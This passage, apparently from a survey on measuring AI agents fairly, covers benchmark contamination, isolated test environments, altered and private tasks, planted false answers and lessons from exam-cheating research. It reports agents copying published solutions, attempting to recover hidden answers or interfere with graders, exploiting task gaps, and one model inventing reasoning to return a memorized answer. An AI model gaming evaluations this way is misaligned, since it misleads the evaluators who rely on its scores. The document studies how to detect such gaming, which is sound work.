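Saved pages can also be easier to handle than live ones. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) tested fact-extraction systems on copies of web pages from the early 2010s and on the live versions in November 2025, using only pages where the correct fact had not changed. With GPT-4o, the standard methods' accuracy scores were about 15% lower on the live pages. The test covered only 100 pages. The copies were also more than ten years old, and the difference would probably be smaller with recent ones.

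The forecasting experiments give a better idea of how much useful information a fixed archive leaves out. Wang and colleagues ran the eight models in their forecasting test with only an archive of about 20 million news pages and some Wikipedia articles, and again with screened web search added. The archive alone gave the models about four fifths of the improvement they got from both together. It fell short mainly on technology, health and culture, where questions often depended on announcements by companies or regulators that a news archive may not include. An evaluator can use a comparison like this to find out which kinds of sources to add.

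A fixed collection can contain leaked answers. If the builders save pages after the benchmark is published, they may save copies of the answers, and every later agent will be able to find them. Saving the pages before publication is safer. A fixed collection also doesn't remove what a model already knows. When Pang and colleagues switched off web and file access, GPT-5.5 still answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions. An evaluator should therefore report a score without search next to the score with the collection.

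Evaluators still need some live runs to support claims about how agents work on the open web. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends testing the same agent under several conditions announced in advance, such as the live web, a fixed copy and copies from different dates. If an agent does much better on the live web, the evaluator should check its transcripts to see whether it found better sources or leaked answers.

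### Cutting the agent off

Blocking and freezing search results is of little use if the agent can reach the internet another way. An isolated environment prevents this by giving the test machine no general network access. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) combines isolation with a fixed copy of the web. Its agents work on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. They can search and read pages saved on October 1, 2026, before the tasks came out, but they cannot download software, data or models. A separate machine without internet access grades the finished work on cases the agents have not seen.

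The researchers audited all 2,912 runs and found attempts to cheat in 38 of them (1.3%). Attempts to recover hidden answers or interfere with the grader never raised a score. Eight runs gained some credit by other means, such as exploiting gaps in a task, and the researchers set those scores to zero. Isolation therefore protected the answers well, but evaluators still need to read transcripts.

Surprisingly, removing web search made no measurable difference to scores when five models attempted every task with and without it. Agents rarely searched unless told to, so Cole and colleagues told two models to research earlier work before writing any code. The models searched in 79 of 80 such runs, but they scored the same as in runs with that instruction and no web access. The agents usually knew the relevant methods already and struggled to adapt them to the problem. The tasks were chosen to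 require a lot of work beyond any published method, so this result would not carry over to a test of finding facts.

When honest agents need software packages, as in CAISI's tests, an evaluator can supply them in advance or provide a local copy of the package library that contains only releases up to the date of the bug report. With such a copy, an agent working on the Django username task could install everything the old code needs, but no later release that contains the fix. Someone has to prepare the copy for each task and check that it is complete, because an honest agent will fail if a required package is missing.

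## New, private and altered questions

Blocklists and isolated machines keep agents away from public answers. Evaluators can instead leave the web open and use questions whose answers are not on it. These can be questions that nobody has published an answer to yet, questions whose answers the evaluator keeps secret, or questions that the evaluator has changed so that the published answer is wrong.

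### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, takes its problems from three competition sites and records each problem's release date. Evaluators can then limit a model's test to problems released after its training cutoff. Old problems gradually drop out of use because each new generation of models has more recent training data.

Adding new problems protects a test only if evaluators use them. The sixth release contains 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, still used that release in September 2026, when the newest problems in it were 17 months old.

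*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a program that automatically collects new software repair tasks. The paper compares models' scores on tasks from January 2025 with their scores on tasks from March and April, and only GPT-4.1's score fell noticeably. Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), offers 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, collected without manual checking. New repair tasks are therefore no longer scarce, but their solutions are usually already public.

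If agents can search the web, they need questions whose solutions are not online. One approach is to enter agents in live hacking competitions, before anyone has posted solutions. *CTFusion* (2026) tested two agents this way in five competitions. They solved 7.2% and 5.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 16.3% and 12.6% on NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of old puzzles. Memorized or leaked solutions may have helped the agents with the old puzzles, but the live puzzles may also have been harder. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are also old by now.

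Another approach is to pay people to write tasks and never publish the solutions in the project. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks for 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI. No later release of those projects contains the official fix. (DeepSWE's own runs still keep the agents offline.)

The answer to a new question may already be public. A competition problem may need the same trick as one from ten years ago, or another project may have fixed the same kind of bug. The question's release date does not reveal such overlap. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 software tasks written by experts, includes a check for similarity against 93 public benchmark datasets. This check can catch near copies in those datasets, but not a solution in a forum thread.

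### Comparing one edition with the next

When the questions change, a higher score may mean a better agent or easier questions. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) compared scores on repair tasks from early 2024 to early 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on each quarter's tasks, so the newer ones were not clearly harder. But this was only one agent, and its scores could also have stayed level if the model remembered some older repairs and the newer tasks were a little easier.

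Correcting faulty tasks can change scores much more. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares editions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The average pass rate on one corrected task rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53% to 37%, because the old grader had accepted outputs that the repaired one rejects. An unchanged agent can therefore get a different total score on the new edition. To compare results across editions, evaluators can run older agents on the new one, or keep some tasks unchanged and report scores on them separately. However, the unchanged tasks have the longest time to leak.

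A benchmark can also become too easy before its answers spread. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. The best agents already pass 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. The paper therefore separates out 51 hard tasks, but the best system fails only one of them.

### Questions about future events

*WorldCup Arena* (2026) points out that evaluators want questions whose answers do not exist when the agent starts work, and that refreshing a benchmark is only a substitute for this. For example, an agent asked on Friday who will win Saturday's match can search the whole web without finding the result.

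In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), researchers had four models forecast the tournament's 104 matches. The models chose the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, so any difference in their accuracy came from about eight matches, far too few to rank them reliably. No model had a better Brier score than the betting market.

An agent could have submitted the public betting odds as its own forecast and scored at least as well as all four models without making any judgment of its own. Good forecasts of a future event can already be online even though the result is not. To measure independent judgment, an evaluator should record the market's forecast at the same time as the agent's and report how much the agent improves on it.

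Live forecasting is also slow, because evaluators have to wait for the events. Replaying past events is quicker, but evaluators again have to hide pages published later. Even when researchers prepare the background material themselves, later information gets in. In *LEAF* (2026), human reviewers found that 8.6% of the material from an unchecked automated search leaked information from after the cutoff. Having a second agent cross-check the material cut this to 1.6%.

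Models with different training cutoffs are also hard to compare. Forecasts are often less accurate for events further past a model's training cutoff, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). A newer model may therefore win partly because it knows more recent history, so evaluators should report each model's cutoff. The greatest limitation of forecasting questions is that few other tasks have an answer that will appear on a known date.

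### What secrecy protects

If only the evaluator has the answers, nobody else can post them or train a model on them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private for this reason. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a combination of restricted access and legal protections. Legal protections may discourage developers from training on the code, but they don't stop an agent from opening a public repository, as the Open Library case shows.

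Tests hidden from an agent during a run are not necessarily private. Terminal-Bench's agents do not see the grading tests while they work, but the dataset is on an online hub. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) recounts an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which the model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. One task was to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but when researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the four ranges that the hidden test checks. Blocking web access would not have prevented this, because the model did not need to search.

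Using a private test can also expose its questions. Unless evaluators run the model on their own machines, they have to send every question to the company that provides the model. They can keep the answers on a separate grading server, and a contract can forbid the company to store the questions, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the company complies.

Agents can also pick up hints from earlier agents' search queries. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* describes Anthropic's finding that some online shops turn each search query into a permanent public page. An agent that searches such a shop for part of a test question leaves its guesses there for later agents to find. These pages may not contain the answer, but they can show how an earlier agent broke the problem down. The post suggests looking for such pages before releasing a benchmark and again between runs.

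Search services may also keep copies of pages that agents open. In tests described in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI's service quoted an outdated version of a page in about 60% of follow-up questions, even though it had just fetched the new version. Anthropic's service never did this. OpenAI's service probably used a stored copy, which different customers may share. If so, a page with private test material could remain available to agents after the evaluator deletes it.

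### What outsiders can no longer check

The public has to take much about a private benchmark on trust. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot inspect the mix of tasks in a closed benchmark, rule out that a company chose tasks that suit its own agent, or tell whether the results apply to other users.

Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for faulty tasks either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* had to repair or retire about two thirds of the tasks in a widely used public benchmark. A private one could have just as many faults, and fewer people could notice them. Evaluators could address some of these doubts by letting an independent auditor read the tasks and by publishing a random sample. They could also use the sample to compare scores on public and private tasks, though a small sample reveals only large differences. With 24 public and 76 private tasks, and an agent that passes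 about half of them, a gap of less than about 23 points could be due to chance.

### Comparing exposed questions with secure ones

Testing organizations have long used such comparisons to find people who have seen the questions in advance. Many exams now run almost all year, so people who take one early can pass the questions on. One precaution, described in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, is to cap the share of test takers who see any one question, for example at 20%, but some questions will leak anyway.

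The basic method is to compare a person's results on reused questions with their results on new ones. Suppose a test has 30 of each, all equally hard. Someone who gets 18 of the new questions right should get about 18 of the reused ones right, and a score of 28 on the reused ones is unlikely to be luck. Questions on real tests vary in difficulty, so researchers first estimate each question's difficulty from many people's answers, then calculate how likely a person of a given ability is to answer it correctly.

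McLeod's version, summarized in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, starts with a prior probability that the test taker has seen the questions and updates it after every answer. On a 28-question test with 15 leaked questions, it flagged 80% of cheaters and 3% of honest test takers. If only 5 in 100 test takers had cheated, about 4 in 10 of the people it flagged would be honest.

Many such methods require the tester to know which questions have leaked. One licensing organization believed that 64 of the 170 questions on its exam had leaked. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data* (2019) uses that exam to try a method that looks for suspicious test-takers and suspicious questions together, without a list of leaked questions. Chen (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, instead monitors each question over time for a sudden change in how people answer it. A more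 sensitive alarm catches leaks sooner but also causes testers to discard more sound questions, and a change in the curriculum can set it off too.

These statistics apply only partly to agents. A testing organization may have thousands of largely unrelated test takers, while an evaluator may have a few dozen models with overlapping training data and similar search tools. If nearly all of the models find a leaked answer, the question will look easy instead of leaked. But evaluators can rerun the same agent without web access. If its advantage on the exposed questions shrinks, the lost part probably came from the web, through either leaked answers or honest research. If the advantage stays the same, memory or easier questions are likelier causes.

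### How many versions of a question are enough?

Examiners can also give different people different questions. Chen, West and Zilles (2018), in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?*, studied how many versions are needed to deter cheating. They used data from an engineering course whose 425 students could choose when to take each exam over several days, so those who went early could tell the others what was on it.

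Some exam problems had also appeared in the homework, which students could keep practicing. The researchers looked for students who, after the first person had taken the exam, practiced those problems far more than chance would explain. They classified an average of 5.5% of students per exam as cheaters by this rule. To estimate how much the cheaters gained, the researchers compared the cheaters' scores with other students' scores and adjusted for how both groups did on exam problems that had not appeared in the homework.

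Each student received one problem from a pool of one, two or four, always with random numbers. The last column shows how much more of the pool the cheaters had practiced than other students had.

| Problems in the pool | Cheaters' advantage | 95% interval | Extra share practiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 points | 9.1 to 16.5 | 43 points |
| 2 | 2.1 points | −5.1 to 9.4 | 22 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points | −5.7 to 8.8 | 17 points |

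Cheaters still gained about 13 points when everyone had the same problem with different numbers, presumably because they had practiced the method. Most of this advantage disappeared with two or four different problems.

The researchers recommend pools of four and think three would probably be enough, although they had no pools of three. The intervals are wide enough that an advantage of about 9 points could remain in either of the larger pools. The result for two problems may be too low, because honest students averaged 89% on them, which left cheaters little room to do better. A follow-up by Silva, West and Zilles (2020) found that students who could choose their exam time scored only about 3% higher on average than those who took the exam together, and that randomized questions reduced this advantage.

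Pools of this size would do little against agents. Preparing for four problems takes a student more time and memory than preparing for one, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly why larger pools worked. An agent can instead search for the version it receives, so four published versions with answers help it almost as much as one. A program that generates new numbers for every run protects the final answer, but an agent can still find the method and apply it. Evaluators have to decide whether applying a known method is part of the capability they intend to measure.

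### Altered tasks for agents

Evaluators can change the tasks in an existing benchmark, rather than write a new one, and see whether scores fall. Lo and Lo built MaxxBench by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updating the solutions and tests to match. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models had become too closely adapted to the original tasks, but an altered task may also be harder for a model that has seen neither version.

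Other studies have made changes that should not affect the solution. *Reveree* (2026) took hacking puzzles that a model had already solved, changed their names or descriptions, and ran the model again. On one set of puzzles, the solve rate changed by at most 5 percentage points for any model. On another it fell, though the models still solved most of the puzzles. Because only solved puzzles were rerun, some failures on the second attempt may be due to chance.

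*Capture the Flags* (2026) rewrites a puzzle's code so that it behaves the same but looks different. The rewritten code is also more complex, so a model may fail because the code is harder to read.

Controlling what a model has seen can separate memory from difficulty. *ALIAS* (2026) does this for TLA+, a language for specifying how computer systems should behave. The researchers split the tasks into two halves and trained one copy of a model on each, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. If replacing names with random ones lowers both copies' scores equally, memory can't be the cause. They also found that much of the fall in scores came from the grading, which required names the model had never been given.

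When training a model is impractical, a less familiar benchmark can serve as a control. *VeRA* (2026) put new values into problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the scores of 16 models fell by an average of 14.2 points. It did the same to a benchmark of similar difficulty that fewer people use. If new values simply make problems harder, scores should fall just as much on both.

### Counting the old answer

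Evaluators can alter a task so that its published answer becomes wrong, then count how often agents still submit that answer. Copying is one of the few reasons an agent would do so, whereas a fall in the score can have many causes.

In the Django username task, the published repair changes the pattern to `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. If the evaluator adds a sentence to the bug report stating that usernames may no longer contain a plus sign, the correct pattern becomes `^[\w.@-]+\Z`, and an agent that copies the published line will fail. But an honest agent that overlooks the added sentence will submit the same line, and an agent that notices the change can copy the published line and delete the plus sign. A good alteration therefore makes the old answer useless rather than almost right, and hard to reach by an honest mistake. Numerical questions are often better for this. If the readings in the blood alcohol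 question change, few mistakes will produce the old answer of 02:30.

*Lazy Grounding* (2026), a study of how to mislead search agents, explains how to alter questions that require web research. The question writer changes one important condition, such as a date range or what to compare, but keeps the names, topic and type of answer so that the new question brings up similar search results. The new question must be clear and must not be a trick.

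Several studies have tested for memorization by altering questions and counting how often models still give the original answers. In *LastingBench* (2025), researchers reworded questions to contradict the originals, and Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of those from one dataset. *ReverseMath* (2026) reports that models did this more often on older mathematics benchmarks than on newer ones. In one case, a model correctly worked out that the answer was −1, then invented a reason to change it to 20, the original answer. *MatheMagic* (2025) compares the number of original answers with the number expected by chance, which is necessary to tell whether the count is evidence of memorization.

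An agent with web access can get the old answer to an altered task from memory or from a search. Running the altered tasks without web access shows how many old answers come from memory or mistakes.

An invented example shows what the count adds. An agent attempts 200 original tasks and their altered versions once each, and gets 132 of the originals (66%) right. The table shows three situations that could produce that score.

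| Situation | Altered tasks right | Old answer submitted | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in 30 pairs; versions equally hard | 102 | 34 | 64 |
| Never copies; altered versions harder | 102 | 4 | 94 |
| Copies in 30 pairs; altered versions easier | 132 | 32 | 36 |

In the first situation, the agent finds the published answer for 30 pairs and submits it for both versions, so it gets the original right and the altered version wrong. It works out its own answers for the other 170 pairs and solves 60% of each version, or 102 originals and 102 altered questions. Four of its wrong answers to the altered questions in those 170 pairs happen to match the published answer to the original.

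An evaluator can tell whether the agent copied from the number of old answers, but not from the scores alone. The score fell by 15 points in both the first and second situations, but the agent never copied in the second, where the altered tasks were just harder. In the third, the agent copied 30 times, but the score did not fall because easier tasks made up for the loss.

The evaluator can estimate how many old answers are honest mistakes by writing extra pairs and publishing neither version. If the agent gives the original's answer to about 2% of those altered tasks, about 4 of the 34 old answers in the first situation are probably mistakes and 30 are copies. The extra pairs also show whether the altered versions are harder. With 200 pairs, the estimated copying rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

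The 15-point fall also overstates how much copying raised the score. The agent solved 60% of the tasks it didn't copy. If the 30 copied tasks were about as hard as the rest, it could probably have solved about 18 of them. Without copying, it would then have scored about 60% on the originals, 6 points below its actual score.

### Planted false answers

Evaluators can also leave the question unchanged and plant a false answer where someone trying to copy will find it. Daily Nous' *Am I the unethical one?* (2023) reports that Garret Merriam, a philosophy professor at Sacramento State University, did this after finding an old copy of his final exam on Quizlet. Quizlet removed the copy at his request, and he uploaded one with wrong answers, most of them obviously so to anyone who had followed the course.

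That term's exam shared 45 multiple-choice questions with the planted copy. Merriam calculated that a student had about a 1% chance of matching 19 of the planted answers by coincidence. He suspected the 40 of his 96 students who matched at least that many, and about two thirds of them confessed.

With a 1% threshold, Merriam could expect to accuse about one student wrongly if all 96 were honest. Most of the 40 were far above the threshold. The calculation is still rough, because students choose some wrong answers more often than others. Answers from earlier terms would have been a better guide to how often honest students chose each one.

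Merriam's critics called this entrapment. He replied that he had not encouraged anyone to cheat and had only set up a kind of camera on a site that people use for cheating. In the comments, the philosopher Douglas Portmore objected that planting the exam made cheating easier, and that teachers should try to prevent cheating before trying to catch more of it. Fewer students would have cheated if Merriam had left the exam offline. Portmore suggested telling students that planted answers exist, but not where.

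Honorlock, an online proctoring company, has turned the idea into a product. According to The State Press (2022), its patent describes rewriting exam questions with substitute characters, so that a student who pastes a question into a search engine sees Honorlock's decoy page high in the results. The page records details such as the student's IP address. In The Markup's *A Network of Fake Test Answer Sites Is Trying to Incriminate Students* (2022), the researcher Ceceilia Parnther compares this to a teacher who puts the answer key on every desk and punishes students who look. A visit to the page is weaker evidence than Merriam's, because it does not show that the student used the answer.

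The entrapment objection is weaker when the purpose is to correct an agent's score and nobody faces punishment. The more practical problem is that false answers can mislead honest agents. *AgentLSD* (2026) describes hacking puzzles that include fake secret strings to test whether an agent stops too early. An agent that submits a fake string may have done the intended work and been fooled at the end. A false answer meant to detect copying therefore has to be somewhere an honest agent would have no reason to rely on, such as a page that claims to be the test's answer key.

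The kind of false answer also affects how well an evaluation detects copying. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) uses three kinds for 418 factual questions: a plausible answer, such as one that used to be correct; the right answer to a different question; and an invented name or number. An honest agent with an outdated source could easily give the first kind but would hardly ever give the second. The second kind is therefore the best of the three, provided the evaluator checks that it isn't also an acceptable answer to the question being asked.

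Evaluators should avoid putting false answers on the public web, where the answers could mislead other people and agents or end up in training data. Deleting the page later might not help if a search service has kept a copy. It is safer to add a page with the false answer only to the results of the evaluator's own search tool. Evaluators who do this should disclose it when they publish the scores.

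## What contract cheating research shows about judging finished work

Sometimes an evaluator has an agent's finished work but no transcript. A lecturer who suspects that a student bought an essay also has to judge from the text alone. To measure how well markers spot bought work, researchers have mixed bought assignments with ones that students wrote themselves.

### Markers who know what to look for

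Much of the evidence comes from Deakin University in Australia. In a pilot study, seven markers read the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, including six that the researchers had bought from contract cheating websites. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) reports a larger follow-up study with 15 markers in four subjects. Each marker judged 20 assignments, again including six bought ones, then attended a three-hour workshop and judged 20 more. At the workshop, markers discussed four of the assignments that had misled them most, learned which of the four were bought, and listed warning signs.

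| | Bought work caught (sensitivity) | Real work cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 7 markers | 62% | 96% |
| Before the workshop, 15 markers | 58% | 83% |
| After the workshop, same markers | 82% | 87% |

Only the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. The workshop may not have caused all of it, because practice or an easier second batch could also have helped. Results also varied a lot by subject. The two marketing markers caught a third of the bought assignments before the workshop and all of them afterwards, but each figure is based on only 12 judgments.

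All these markers knew they were looking for bought work. In contrast, Lines gave no warning to the markers in *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?* (2016). She bought 26 history essays from 13 websites, and three academics graded them, believing that students had written them, without suspecting otherwise. According to the grades listed in Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016), 18 of the 26 essays passed, and text-matching software found copied material in only three. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith also describe a study in which ten markers who had not been warned graded two bought assignments and noticed nothing wrong with either.

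The difference between 0% and 58% does not show exactly how much a warning helps, because Lines's essays may have been harder to spot than Deakin's, but it probably helps a great deal. Some of Lines's essays contained clues that an alert marker could have found, such as a ghostwriter's name in the document's properties. A reviewer who checks an agent's work only for correctness will probably miss similar clues.

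### How often a flag is right

In the Deakin studies, 30% of the assignments were bought, because the researchers needed enough of them to measure sensitivity. The real share is almost certainly much lower. *How well do students know their writing?* (Quesnel and Stoesz, 2025) cites estimates that between 2% and 11.5% of students engage in contract cheating, and Dawson and Sutherland-Smith cite a figure of 15.7%. The share of assignments may be lower still, because a student who buys one may write all the others.

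Let $p$ be the share of assignments that are bought, $s$ the markers' sensitivity and $c$ their specificity. The chance that a flagged assignment is really a bought one is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

If 300 of 1,000 assignments are bought, markers as accurate as those in the pilot would flag 186 of the bought ones and 28 of the 700 real ones, so 87% of their flags would be right. If only 50 are bought, they would flag 31 of those and 38 of the 950 real ones, so 45% of their flags would be right. The table repeats the calculation for the larger study.

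| | Flags that are right if 30% is bought | Flags that are right if 5% is bought |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 87% | 45% |
| Before the workshop | 59% | 15% |
| After the workshop | 73% | 25% |

The trained markers caught more bought work than the pilot's markers did, but their flags would be less reliable because they also flagged about three times as much real work. When cheating is rare, a small change in specificity greatly changes the share of flags that are correct. Because the pilot was small, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from 89% to 99%. If 5% of the work were bought, the share of correct flags could therefore be from about 23% to 77%.

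Copying rates vary even more between agent benchmarks. CAISI found copying in about one in a thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified, while Shao and colleagues found it in 61% of GPT-5.5's passes on Frontier Science. If a reviewer were as accurate on both benchmarks as the pilot's markers, fewer than 2% of the reviewer's flags would be right at the first rate and about 96% at the second. An evaluator therefore needs a rough estimate of how common copying is before deciding how much to trust a reviewer's flags.

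A second marker can help. If an assignment flagged by one marker has a 45% chance of having been bought, a flag from a second, equally accurate marker raises that chance to about 93%. But this assumes the two markers make unrelated mistakes. If an honest but unusual assignment misleads them both, the second flag adds little evidence.

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith regard a marker's suspicion as a crucial first step, but warn that it may not be enough to prove an allegation. Building a case can be almost impossible, even when the marker is sure. By contrast, an evaluator who gets a suspicious result from an agent can run the agent again.

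### Comparing new work with old

Markers may do better if they can compare an assignment with the student's earlier work. Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019) describes another Deakin experiment, with 24 markers and an early version of Turnitin's Authorship Investigate. Each marker judged 20 assignments, six of which had been bought. They then saw a report comparing the assignment with seven earlier ones by the same student, on features such as sentence length and complexity, and could change their decision.

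Detection rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false accusations. Part of the gain may have come from looking at the work a second time rather than from the report. Even with the software, these markers detected a smaller share of the cheating than the trained markers in the earlier study, although the assignments were different.

Such software uses stylometry, the measurement of writing habits. *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry* (Ison, 2020) gives an example from the Federalist Papers, in which Alexander Hamilton never used "whilst" and James Madison never used "while". Programs measure many less distinctive habits at once, including average sentence length and common sequences of letters, in texts by a known author and in texts by other people. They then calculate which group a new text resembles more.

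Ison tried three free programs on passages of about 500 words from an aviation journal. Their average accuracy ranged from 33% to 88.9%. In one test, a program reached at most 25% accuracy until Ison changed its settings, and then it reached 87.5%. Settings chosen this way may not work as well on new texts. Published articles may also be easier to tell apart than the work of students, whose writing changes as they learn.

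Cheating services have adapted as well. Thomas Lancaster, who studies contract cheating at Imperial College London, told Times Higher Education that he had seen one provider advise students to hire the same writer for every assignment. The style then stays the same across a student's submissions, so comparing them reveals nothing unusual.

Style is even weaker evidence of copying for agents than for students. A style check can suggest that somebody else wrote the text, but an agent that reads the official Open Library code and then writes its own version will use its usual variable names and comments. Code pasted in unchanged might look different from the agent's usual work, but so might an honest repair, since a good programmer follows the conventions of the surrounding code.

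Comparing performance under different conditions may be more useful than judging the finished work alone. Quesnel and Stoesz mention Australian research suggesting that a gap between a student's supervised and unsupervised grades can indicate outsourcing. For an agent, the equivalent is the gap between its scores with and without web access.

### When correct answers look alike

A physics problem leaves a student fewer choices than an essay does, and it may have only one correct answer. Students can order that answer from sites such as Chegg, where Tongyi Deep Research found one of its medical exam questions. Subscribers post questions for others to answer and can read the answers to everyone else's, so an answer that one student requests can leak to later students and agents.

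Lancaster and Cotarlan (2021), in *Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website*, counted the questions posted on Chegg in computer science, physics, chemistry and two branches of engineering. The total rose from 3.05 million in the year to August 2019 to 5.34 million in the year to August 2020. Nearly all the growth came after the pandemic moved teaching and exams online. The daily average was 13% higher than a year earlier from September to March, and 196% higher from April to August. On the one day they checked in 2020, about 86% of questions had been answered.

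Some questions included their mark values or what looked like randomized numbers, which suggests they came from online exams. Lancaster and Cotarlan conclude that students can post a question and receive the answer before an exam ends. But their totals also include textbook problems and ordinary homework, and students working alone at home may have needed more legitimate help. The tripling in questions therefore does not measure how much cheating grew.

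A marker who sees only a correct number cannot tell whether it came from Chegg. Many software repairs, including the change from `$` to `\Z` in the Django username task, pose the same problem.

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) compares successful repairs by five agents on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' official fixes. The agents used the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Depending on the agent and model, between 43% and 68% of successful repairs had a different structure from the official fix. But on tasks that a person could finish in under 15 minutes, 51% of the successful repairs by one agent, Agentless, matched the official fix apart from details such as formatting, names and constants.

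Web searches do not explain this pattern, because OpenHands, the only one of the five agents that looked things up in a browser, had the highest rates of structurally different repairs. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps and makes short, local edits like those developers make for simple bugs. Some of its matches may have come from memory, but many simple bugs have one obvious repair.

How strongly a match with the official repair suggests copying depends on how often honest repairs match it too. Suppose an agent copied 5% of its successful repairs, and every copied repair matches the official one. If half of its honest repairs also match, a matching repair has only about a 10% chance of being a copy. If just 1% of its honest repairs match, the chance is about 84%. An evaluator can estimate how often honest repairs match on each task by running several agents without web access, although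 some of those agents may remember the fix.

Finished work is much harder to judge when a model may have memorized the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized fixes in SEC-bench, a set of 300 C and C++ security repairs. They scored similarity by giving 60% of the weight to the changed lines and 40% to the structure of the surrounding code, ignoring comments and the wording of error messages. They counted any repair scoring above 0.75 as probably memorized.

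By this measure, 11% of repairs were probably memorized when models saw only the faulty part of the code, and 25% when agents had the whole project. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the official fix. But the agents could also compile the code and test their repairs, so they may have written a larger number of correct repairs, and correct repairs tend to resemble each other. The researchers validated the score by asking people whether pairs of repairs were similar. This shows that the score measures similarity, but not that the similarity comes from memory.

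Shen and colleagues then built new tasks by moving old flaws into later versions of the programs and rewriting the nearby code. On these tasks, at most 1.4% of any tested agent's repairs scored above 0.75. Scores may have fallen because the agents could no longer rely on memory, or because the chosen tasks were harder. About 40% of the repairs scored zero, meaning they changed none of the places the reference repair changed. The researchers do not claim to have identified exactly what the models memorized.

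The choice of measure also affects how similar two repairs appear. *AgenticRepair* (2026) compared another agent's 298 repairs on SEC-bench with the official ones, line by line. None was identical, and only two scored 0.70 or more for overlap between the changed lines. The average overlap was 0.12 for changed lines and 0.58 for changed files, so the agent often edited the right files but wrote different code. Its repairs may have been more original than those in *PatchBench*, but a line comparison can also fail to detect that two repairs do the same thing with different code.

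A match is much stronger evidence when it includes details that the task did not require. Shen and colleagues found that many official security fixes also contain unrelated changes. An agent that makes the same unrelated changes has almost certainly seen the official fix, possibly during training. But an agent can also copy the idea of a repair and write it differently, so a repair that looks original is not evidence of honest work.

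### Asking about the work

If the finished work does not show whether the student wrote it, a teacher can question the student about it. Software can do this for large classes. Quesnel and Stoesz studied Auth+, which gives students a quiz of about three minutes on an assignment they have just submitted. Students have to tell their own sentences from other students' sentences and from altered versions of their own, and fill in missing words. The software flags any score below 75%.

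Nine of the 24 computer science students fell below that threshold on their final paper. Quiz scores were not clearly related to the warning signs of cheating that the instructor and graders had looked for. Students who remembered a short passage better in a separate test also tended to do better on the quiz. Nobody knew which students, if any, had cheated, so the study could not measure the quiz's sensitivity or specificity. But the students had volunteered for research on software that detects cheating, and many of the nine were probably honest and had forgotten their exact words.

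The quiz can also miss cheating. In preliminary results from later experiments, people who studied an outsourced or AI-generated text before submitting it scored well enough to pass as its author. Quesnel and Stoesz suggest asking about the meaning of the work instead, because people remember what they wrote longer than its exact wording.

In an oral examination, an examiner can question a student about the work and follow up vague answers. Lines recommended that students give oral presentations on their essays, and Dawson and Sutherland-Smith suggested oral examinations when a marker is suspicious. Neither study measured how accurately oral examinations identify cheating. These examinations take a lot of staff time, and Dawson and Sutherland-Smith are concerned about students who must answer in a second language. A student who studies a bought essay carefully might also pass.

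Asking people questions about their work can still reveal copying, because understanding someone else's work takes effort. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers generally understood AI-generated code less well than code they had written themselves. Two said they could not remember their original code because they had copied generated solutions. An examiner who asked them to explain the code might well have noticed that they had copied it.

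An agent has much less trouble explaining copied work than a student does. It can read a downloaded repair in seconds and explain every line, and the repair is usually still in its working context when the questions begin. A copying agent can explain why `\Z` is safer than `$` as well as an honest one can. If the evaluator asks in a new session, neither agent will remember the run, but both can read the repair again. Asking an agent directly whether it copied also tests its honesty.

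A new task is more informative than a question about the old one. After the Open Library case, for example, an evaluator could ask Claude Opus 4.8 to add support for an invented book-data format that has no public code. The agent should start in a new session without web access or the copied files, which it could otherwise adapt. An altered version of the original task also works if the old solution gives little help.

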